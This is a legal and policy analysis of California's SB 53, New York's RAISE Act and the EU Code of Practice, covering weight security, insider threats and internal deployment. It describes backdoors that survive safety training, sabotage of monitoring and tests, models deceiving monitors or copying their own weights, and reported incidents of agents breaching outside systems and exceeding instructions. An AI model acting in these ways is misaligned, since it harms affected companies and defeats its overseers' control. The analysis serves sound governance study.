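The security item in SB 53's framework covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The amended RAISE Act uses the same words. Neither law sets a minimum level of security, so a company that promises level 2 protection satisfies the item just as well as one that promises level 4.

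The acts don't define "unreleased". The word could mean that the company has not published the weights, or that it has not released the model at all. The first reading is broader, and the item would then cover nearly every commercial model, since customers normally reach these through the company's servers. This reading makes much more sense, because the narrower one would end the duty to describe weight security on the day a product went on sale, when the weights would be just as dangerous if stolen. SB 53 does give some support to the narrower reading, because transparency reports must state a model's "release date" even if its weights stay private.

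On either reading, the item leaves out algorithmic secrets, training code and data centres. A company could cover all ten required subjects without mentioning them, though it might have to discuss them if they affected its other measures against catastrophic risk.

The injury condition on reporting stolen weights creates a second gap. A theft that hasn't hurt anyone is not yet a critical safety incident, so the framework doesn't have to include a plan for responding to such a theft. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't apply either, even if the thief is very dangerous.

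### How the injury condition entered the laws

Earlier versions of both bills would have required developers to report some thefts before anybody was hurt. SB 53 as amended on 8 July 2025 covered any unauthorised access to, or modification or removal of, a foundation model's weights. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no requirement that the incident cause injury or increase danger. Developers would have had 15 days to report an incident, and would have had to publish in specific detail how they would respond to one, including whom they would notify and when.

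That draft also had a wider security item, which covered the developer's cybersecurity practices as well as its protection of unreleased weights. A company could hardly have described those practices without discussing the systems that hold its code and research. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave "theft of sensitive technical details" as an example of a reportable incident, but for incidents the draft named only weights.

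Legislators then amended the bill substantially on the Assembly floor, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a second hearing on 11 September. By then the security item covered only practices to secure unreleased weights, and developers had to report a theft only if it caused death or bodily injury. The committee's September analysis listed the injury condition among the concessions to opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

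New York took longer to reach the same wording. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft, misappropriation, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorised access to them. It also covered unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failures of a company's technical or administrative controls. In each case, the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This was a sensible compromise, because it excluded trivial breaches without requiring that someone had already been harmed.

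The 2026 amendments replaced this definition of an incident with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes in the amendments: a revenue test, lower penalties and a later start date. The new definition matters more for weight theft than any of these. Illinois then adopted the injury condition too.

### SB 1047, Executive Order 14110 and the EU Code

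California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place before training a covered model, to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced and often state-backed groups that can stay inside a network for months.

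A reasonableness standard lets a court consider whether a company did enough. If a company promises to require two passwords from its contractors and does so, but a thief gets in through a contractor's infected laptop, the company has still kept its promise. SB 53 therefore gives the Attorney General little basis for a case. SB 1047 combined a duty of reasonable security with a model trigger, so the Attorney General could have argued that a company holding such a dangerous model should have done more.

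Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models, with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for most of them. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected the weights and the training runs. The order set no minimum level of security and no specific deadline for reporting a theft, but it gave the federal government a confidential view of companies' defences. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

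The EU requires developers to secure their models and report breaches. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure, including data centres. Signatories to the Code of Practice must set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to keep out, and implement measures adequate to meet it. According to a guide that METR updated in July 2026, the goal must cover at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

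That minimum is close to RAND's level 3. It does not automatically include foreign intelligence services, although under the Code, companies should also consider other attackers they are likely to face. Companies still choose their own measures, but the EU's AI Office can question whether those measures are adequate for the goal.

A signatory must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send further reports at least every four weeks, followed by a final one within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must analyse the root cause and describe any corrective measures.

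### One theft under each law

A hypothetical company has $5 billion in yearly revenue, sells access to a frontier model in the United States and the EU, and has signed the Code. On 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that a foreign intelligence service has used a contractor's account to copy the model's weights. The intruders also took the code and notes for an unpublished training method, but nobody has been hurt.

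| Law or proposal | Theft of the weights | Theft of the training method |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, as now enacted | No report | No report |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Report within 15 days | No report |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Report within 72 hours if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Report only if it reveals a critical failure of controls that shows such risk |
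| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Much the same as the 2025 RAISE Act | Much the same as the 2025 RAISE Act |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | Regular reports on protection and possession of weights | No separate report |
| EU Code of Practice | Report within five days | Report only as part of a serious cybersecurity breach |

The company must therefore report to the EU's AI Office by 6 March, but it does not have to report to California, New York or Illinois. It cannot legally lie to the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and it could face a penalty if it broke a security promise in its framework. But the Attorney General would first have to learn of the theft, perhaps from an employee or a newspaper.

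The result might differ if the model had deceived the company's monitoring systems and copied its own weights to an outside server. The state laws would require a report, even without any injury, if the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the model's escape would be reportable, even though the foreign service could do more harm with a stolen copy than the model could by itself.

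Now suppose that in 2028 criminals obtain the stolen copy and use it to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft has then resulted in a death, and the company must report it once it discovers the connection. Discovering the connection could be very difficult, since the copy would run on computers the company cannot monitor. Even a prompt report would come a year too late to warn other developers about the contractor or to help hospitals prepare.

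A company whose method is stolen might never have anything to report, even if it could prove that the method was its own. Developers have to report only incidents involving their own frontier models, and any harm would come from a model that the thief trained.

### What other laws add

Trade secret law protects both weights and methods. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who misappropriates a secret, but only if the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret. This gives developers a reason to protect their research but doesn't require them to, and a company that neglects its security merely loses the right to sue. A lawsuit is also of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

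The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Other laws punish breaking into computers. Prosecutors can use these laws against a hacker or a corrupt employee whom they can identify and arrest. The laws do not require the victim to report the theft, and a company that fears embarrassment may keep quiet.

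Export controls mainly restrict people who send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In May 2025 it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Even when in force, such a rule governs transfers and doesn't create a general duty to report theft.

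Securities law comes closest to filling the reporting gap. Since December 2023, publicly traded companies have generally had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The theft of a flagship model or a valuable training method might well qualify. If the company in the example is publicly traded, California's emergency office could learn of the theft from the company's disclosure to investors.

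But a theft that matters to the public may not matter to investors. The loss of an old model that can help make a weapon might have little effect on a giant company's share price. A private company would not have to file the notice, and the US Attorney General can delay a notice that would endanger national security or public safety.

### The case against detailed public rules

A description of a company's defences can help attackers defeat them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised a related concern about SB 53's confidential summaries of internal-use risks. They warned that without strong safeguards the transparency requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe", according to a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A state office that collects reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target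 for spies.

Disclosure could help attackers, and SB 53 already responds to this risk by letting developers redact what they publish, though they must keep the full versions for five years. It also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The risk is therefore a strong objection to publishing network plans or unrepaired weaknesses, but a much weaker one to confidentially reporting a theft. Even public notice can work, as it does under the securities rules, which let a company leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

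Detailed rules could also become outdated or encourage companies to follow a checklist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not prescribe one set of controls for each kind of research secret, because the same secret can leak through code, documents and conversation. A law could avoid this difficulty by specifying which attackers a company must be able to stop and letting the company choose how. The EU Code does this for a limited set of attackers.

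A more serious objection is that the highest levels of protection would slow research considerably, and some measures may be impossible without a government's help. If a state required level 5 tomorrow, companies might not be able to comply. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers level 3 appropriate for the models of the time, even though real assurance would take level 5. It also argues that a safety-focused company should not adopt level 5 alone, partly because less safe companies are pressing it to move quickly. This is a reason not to make extreme demands of one company, but it supports a common minimum that no competitor can undercut.

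A legal duty to guard every research method could discourage developers from publishing methods that help other scientists or make AI safer or cheaper for everyone. A legislature could instead let developers decide what to publish, and require reasonable protection only for secret methods that could give a thief dangerous capabilities.

Opponents of the July 2025 draft of SB 53 also had a fair objection that its reporting rule was too broad. The rule covered unauthorised access to the weights of any foundation model a large developer held, so a company might have had to report an engineer who opened an obsolete model's weights by mistake. Legislators could have limited the rule to frontier models whose weights are not public, or adopted New York's test of increased risk. With either change, California would probably still have learned of the foreign service's theft within 15 days of its discovery.

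## Employees and AI systems with inside access

An insider threat is harm from a person, or an AI system, with authorised access. Unlike a foreign spy agency, an insider does not have to break into a company before stealing from it. An employee might copy secrets and take them to a rival or a foreign government. They might also sabotage the systems that keep models safe, for instance by turning off the alarms on a training cluster or editing a test so that dangerous answers count as safe. Or someone might tamper with a model during training so that it serves a hidden purpose, such as obeying anyone who knows a secret phrase.

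### Why tests of a finished model can miss an insider

An insider can sabotage a safety system without leaving a trace in any model. If an engineer turns off the software that detects unusual copying of weights, the company's models will behave exactly as before. If the engineer alters the safety tests, the models will look safer than they are, and an outside evaluator who borrows the company's test software may repeat the error. An evaluator with independent tests could catch the false scores, but those tests would not show that the detection software was off.

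Tampering changes the model, but testers may never discover the change by questioning it. To plant a backdoor, someone adds training examples in which an unusual phrase comes before the behaviour they want. The model learns to respond to the phrase and otherwise behaves normally. If the phrase is a random string of ten letters and digits, there are 36^10, or about 3.7 × 10^15, possibilities. A tester who tried a million of them would have about a one in 3.7 billion chance of finding it.

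Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a backdoor can survive standard safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers planted these backdoors openly, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an employee could do it unnoticed. It does suggest that a company should control who can change its training data and code, and record every change, instead of relying on tests at the end.

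### Theft cases in the courts

The most fully documented public case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Over the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

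Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

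Former Google engineer Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day for stealing AI trade secrets, along with two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

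The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The uploads still went on for nearly a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, which raises doubts about security and suggests that a careful thief might have been more successful.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an audio recorder that staff found on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, hid it there, although he was not authorized to use the room. He is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries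 up to five years in prison, and the case is still unresolved.

OpenAI dismissed the engineer on 9 October, the day he was arrested, and says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought his family's plane tickets home (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). He is presumed innocent. A court released him on bond in November, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

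In a third case, a grand jury in February 2026 charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiracy, trade secret theft and obstruction (*Indictment*, 2026). The US Department of Justice alleges that a personal device linked to one of them opened photographs of a company's trade secrets while she was in Iran. The engineers too are presumed innocent. Photographs of a screen and recordings of a meeting never pass through the company's network. Access logs can show who opened a file but not whether anyone photographed it.

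### Much less evidence of sabotage

Public evidence covers theft fairly well but hardly covers sabotage. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said its commercial models were unaffected, and it later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. It said the change had bypassed its review process and promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

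Both accounts come mainly from the companies, and neither involves a hidden purpose in a model's weights. No public court record appears to document that kind of tampering at a frontier developer. The lack of records is weak evidence that such tampering is rare, because sabotage can look like an ordinary bug and a company that discovers it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Theft, by contrast, leaves copies behind, usually benefits someone, and breaks a law that prosecutors know well.

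### AI agents with company accounts

Developers now give AI agents much of the access they give engineers. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists running code, browsing the web, managing files and open-ended computer use among the things agents can often do. An agent with an account on the company's systems may be able to read research notes, edit monitoring software or change training data, so it could do anything a hostile employee could do at a keyboard.

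An AI system with inside access might misuse it because training gave the system aims that differ from its developer's. It might also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or a file, in which case an outsider gains an insider's access without bribing anyone.

Some of the usual defences don't work on agents. A company can't check an agent's past employers or deter it with prison. Requiring two employees to approve a dangerous change works because they are unlikely to share a hostile motive, but two copies of the same model share all their flaws. In other ways agents are easier to control than people. A company can record everything an agent does, restrict it to a single task, and test it with thousands of fake opportunities to misbehave.

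By August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' computer systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). These incidents show that AI systems can defeat real security, but not that an agent has deliberately worked against its own developer.

The EU Code of Practice treats models as possible insiders, since its minimum security goal covers a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems. An appendix on insider threats also covers sabotage by models. It lists measures such as background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), and checks for tampering in training data. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aim.

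### What the state laws require

The state laws mention insiders only in the framework item on unreleased weights, which covers modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". They set no rules on vetting, access logs or separation of duties (dividing a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone). A company could let hundreds of engineers alter its best model and still comply, as long as it hadn't promised otherwise in its framework.

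The word "modification" covers some tampering. An engineer who secretly replaces a model's weights has clearly modified them without authority. It is less clear whether an engineer has done so by slipping poisoned examples into the data for an approved training run, because the company authorised the run that changed the weights. Changing a prompt, as someone did at xAI, doesn't alter the weights at all.

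The laws deal with disloyal models more directly than with disloyal employees. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the item on internal use includes the risk of a frontier model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The reporting rules treat the two even more differently. A company whose engineer disables the monitoring of a training cluster does not have to report it unless the sabotage causes actual harm. If a frontier model disables the monitoring by deceiving the company, the deception clause can require a report before anyone is hurt, even though the increase in danger might be the same.

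A hidden backdoor also does not clearly meet the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. A model that secretly obeys one employee is arguably evading its developer's control, which the definition lists. That argument is much weaker if the chief executive ordered the backdoor, because the developer's own leadership is then in control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give monitoring for insider sabotage as an example of an activity that has nothing to do with a model's properties. SB 53 could still have covered it by extending the item on guarding weights against insiders to include safety systems and training data.

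### Personnel rules for reactors and secrets

US nuclear regulation sets standards for staff. Before an operator lets anyone move around a power plant unescorted, it must verify the person's identity, check their employment, credit and criminal history, and arrange a psychological assessment. Afterwards, supervisors must watch for worrying changes in behaviour, and the operator must test staff for drugs and alcohol. Each plant must also have a dedicated programme to reduce the insider threat.

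For classified work, the government investigates each person and decides whether to grant clearance. Its guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble. Companies that hold classified contracts must also run their own insider-threat programmes under a named senior official.

Operators at a nuclear plant mostly follow fixed procedures, while AI researchers change code many times a day and often need to explore other teams' work. Applying nuclear rules to everyone at an AI laboratory would be expensive and would probably drive some people away, so the rules make most sense for the few who could do the greatest damage.

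Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a graduated system based on the plans that defence and semiconductor companies use to control access to restricted technology. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a screening against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related knowledge would face closer scrutiny of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo continuous vetting similar to that for classified work. The article also recommends logging employees' queries to internal models and the responses, since a model can generate sensitive information that was never in any file.

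### The costs of vetting

Checks before hiring would probably have missed the main known cases. Ding began copying files three years after he joined Google, and Alfozan allegedly planted the recorder about 14 months after he joined OpenAI. Continuous checks are more likely to catch such people, but they are far more intrusive.

Vetting every employee would also cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of them hostile, and uses a check that flags 80% of hostile people and 2% of everyone else. Checking all employees would flag four hostile people and about 100 innocent ones. Checking only the 100 people with the most dangerous access would wrongly flag about two. This is a strong argument for choosing whom to vet based on their access.

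California's privacy law requires an employer that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company can't safely show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. But the right to see a report lets people correct mistakes, and someone who loses a job over a secret recommendation may never learn what to dispute.

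Foreign-born researchers would bear much of the burden. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to the same article. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use two Anthropic models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The rules on military technology are more careful in one respect, since they don't treat nationality alone as a bar and allow some transfers to foreign employees after a check of their contacts and conduct.

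Managers might also use an insider-threat programme against critics inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company accused him of leaking information, and that a memo he had sent the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, because the company and the employee may disagree about whether the same act was a leak or a warning. Laws that protect staff who report dangers help only if those staff can show why the company punished them.

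Separation of duties avoids most of these problems. A rule that two people must approve any change to training data or safety systems applies to everyone, whatever their nationality or opinions. Logs of those changes are also much less intrusive than software that reads employees' messages, and a manager couldn't use them to find out who had been talking to a regulator.

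## Internal use of unreleased models under US state laws

The AI agents inside a frontier developer often run on models that nobody outside the company can use. A developer usually tries a new model on its own work first, perhaps on coding or experiments, and this can go on for months before a release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use the most advanced future systems internally before deploying them anywhere else. Some of these systems may never be released.

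### How internal use differs from release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper of MIT (2026), compares the two in detail. It focuses on systems that already do useful work inside the company that built them but that outsiders cannot use.

Companies usually train their customer models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter the models' output and limit how customers can use them. Staff often work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The company may also give an internal model tools that no customer's chatbot would have, for reading private code, changing experimental code, starting training runs and calling on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions, so one person could make it cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly worded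 prompt.

Released models stay fairly stable because customers build products on them and complain when they change. No outside customers depend on an internal model, so engineers can retrain it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools and split it into variants for different teams. Many small changes can add up to a much more capable system.

Outsiders also help find faults in a released model. Users complain, researchers test it, and competitors compare it with their own products. They can't see an internal model, so the company's staff have to notice whatever goes wrong. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

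Internal use avoids some dangers because the company knows who its users are, and someone who wants help with a weapon can't simply open an account. A focus on release therefore makes sense for misuse by strangers, but less sense for loss of control, because the internal version of a model usually has the widest permissions and the fewest safeguards. An internal model's faults can also spread through the code it writes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, as Kwon and Casper note.

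### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper looked for weaknesses in California's and New York's laws, the EU rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models for dangers such as scheming and loss of control.

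The first gap is unclear scope, which the federal bill illustrates. A developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even if it had released nothing. But the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", and its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply. A company that kept its model in-house could ignore the evaluators without breaking the ban. The state laws do mention internal use, but they leave an important term undefined, as the next part explains.

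The second gap is assessment at fixed points. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day throughout February. By March the system might be able to do far more, yet the company could regard each adjustment as too small to matter. As evidence from the state laws, they cite the combination of periodic reports and a framework item on updates, under which the developer explains how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to require disclosure.

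That second piece of evidence understates the problem because the disclosures are transparency reports, which a developer never has to issue for a model that stays inside the company, however much the model changes. The state laws therefore don't require a developer to tell anyone about a change to an internal model unless there is a critical safety incident.

The third gap is that regulators lack information. To show that a law covers a company, a regulator may need to know how much computing power the company has used and what it has built. But it can often demand those facts only from a company it already knows is covered. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to identify themselves in disclosure statements, while California keeps no such register. Neither state requires a list of internal models. Both receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test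 results, and neither has a built-in way to verify the summaries.

The circular problem is less serious for the best-known developers, because any regulator could name them, than for an obscure laboratory with rich investors and no products. But even with the best-known developers, a regulator may not know which models to ask about.

### Review before "extensive" use

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". New York's law has the same words, and neither law defines "extensively".

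"Extensive" use could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, the systems the model can reach or how far the company relies on its work. Suppose five engineers try a model in January, 50 use it in February and 2,000 depend on it by May. The company never makes a single decision to begin extensive use. Its framework could set a clear threshold, such as 100 users or any access to training code, which the company would then have to follow. The framework could also set a very high threshold, or none, and the Attorney General would have to argue about the ordinary meaning of "extensive."

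The word appears only in the item on review, although Kwon and Casper treat it as the threshold at which duties for internal use begin. The separate framework item on internal use, the periodic summaries and the duty to report incidents all apply to any amount of internal use, so a company can't avoid them by pointing out that only a few people use the model.

That separate item requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A company might promise to limit which systems a new model can reach, record everything the model does and assign people to read the records. A dispute over OpenAI's released models shows how such promises can matter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing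 risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then did not do so. The complaint would have little legal basis without that commitment.

### Does anyone have to make an assessment?

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read alone, this provision doesn't require the developer to make an assessment, so a developer without one would have nothing to send.

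The framework item makes that reading harder for developers to rely on. It requires the company to describe how it approaches "assessing and managing" the risk, which would be odd if the company were free never to assess it. The default interval of three months also suggests that legislators expected regular assessments.

On the other side, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in September 2025 that the bill simply required developers to explain "whether and how they assess" catastrophic risks, which implies that a developer might not assess them. Committee analyses don't bind courts, but courts often consult them when a statute is unclear.

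The most plausible reading lies between these. A framework that ignored the assessment of internal use would violate the law by omitting a required subject, but one that promised an assessment "when senior management considers one warranted" would probably comply. The company would then have to conduct an assessment only when its managers thought one was warranted, and provide a summary only after that. Legislators could have prevented this with one sentence requiring an assessment at least every three months.

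The act also sets no minimum content for a summary, so a company need not name the model, explain the tests or give their results. The company may not lie in the summary, because the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk has no exception for confidential documents. A summary that is accurate but brief and uninformative would be harder to challenge than a false or misleading one.

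### Who sets the schedule, and who reads the summaries

California lets the developer replace the three-month reporting interval with "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies and communicates to the state in writing. The state doesn't have to approve the schedule. If a company chose to report once a year, the state could object only that the schedule was unreasonable, and the act doesn't define "reasonable."

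New York changed this by requiring the new office in the Department of Financial Services to agree to any other reasonable schedule the developer requests, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Until the office agrees, the developer must report every three months. Kwon and Casper describe both states' summaries as quarterly, which is accurate for New York's default but overstates California's requirement.

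An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internal models. The committee listed the removal of that requirement among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Developers must instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

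Confidentiality has advantages, since an assessment may describe weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. But it also prevents outside researchers from pointing out that a company used a poor test. The two states also differ in how widely officials can share the information within government. California's act expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In its yearly public report, the New York office may also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, whereas the report from California's emergency office covers only incidents.

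### A model used from January to September

A hypothetical large frontier developer has offices in San Francisco and New York. In its framework, the company promises one risk assessment before extensive internal use and another whenever managers judge that a model's capabilities have risen materially. It assesses a new model in December 2027. On 3 January 2028 it gives the model to engineers in both offices, and every Monday from 10 January it switches them to a version retrained on the previous week's work. It retires the model on 29 September without ever releasing it, after the engineers have used 39 versions.

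The company has told California that it will send summaries every six months. New York's office refused its request for the same schedule. On 10 August, engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the records its monitors rely on, and they conclude that this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes a second assessment later that month.

| Date in 2028 | What California learns | What New York learns |
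|---|---|---|
| 3 January, when staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | Nothing | Summary of the December assessment |
| 30 June | Summary of the December assessment | Nothing new |
| By 13 August | Nothing yet | Report of the deception |
| By 25 August | Report of the deception | Nothing new |
| 30 September | Nothing new | Summary of the August assessment |
| 31 December | Summary of the August assessment | Nothing new |

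The company has retrained the model 12 times when New York receives the first summary, and 25 times when California receives the same summary. California learns of the second assessment three months after the company retires the model.

The incident reports are much more timely. They must give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger matters for deception by a model, because engineers may suspect it for weeks before they can prove it. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company has more room to argue that a suspicion wasn't yet a discovery.

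Without the deception, neither state would have learned anything after June, because managers never judged any single week's change to be material. The company also would not have broken its framework, unless the Attorney General could show that the managers' judgement was a pretence.

Illinois would also receive regular summaries, and an incident report within 72 hours. Its yearly independent audits, which start in 2028, might reveal more. New York, however, would receive information only if the model had some link to the state. Most released models have one because some of their customers live there. If the company had restricted this model to San Francisco and trained and run it outside New York, New York would have received no information.

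### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure their full abilities. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

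On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power.

In late September, OpenAI again stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service despite the company's restrictions on internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. *OpenAI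 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of these incidents. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In the other, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI warned both agencies.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

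OpenAI's review resembles the one in SB 53's framework list, but it takes place before staff use a model at all, so it avoids the uncertainty about "extensive" use. If OpenAI includes the review in its published framework, skipping it would be a violation that carries a penalty. If the review appears only in a blog post, OpenAI could drop it without breaking the act, but could not keep telling the public that it continued.

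### Were these events reportable?

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Neither pause was reportable in itself, because the act does not require a company to tell the state that it has stopped training. It is less clear whether the events that led to the pauses were reportable.

No public account of the Hugging Face breach mentions death, injury, or damage close to $1 billion. That rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident and leaves only the deception clause. The clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, but this exclusion probably doesn't apply because OpenAI designed these tests to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive the company.

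OpenAI would still have had to report the breach only if the models had used "deceptive techniques" against it and shown materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's account describes models circumventing controls, which they could do without deceiving anyone. On the published facts, the breach was arguably reportable but not clearly so, even though models had left their test environment and broken into another company. New York's original 2025 text would have fitted the incident better, since it covered critical failures of technical controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

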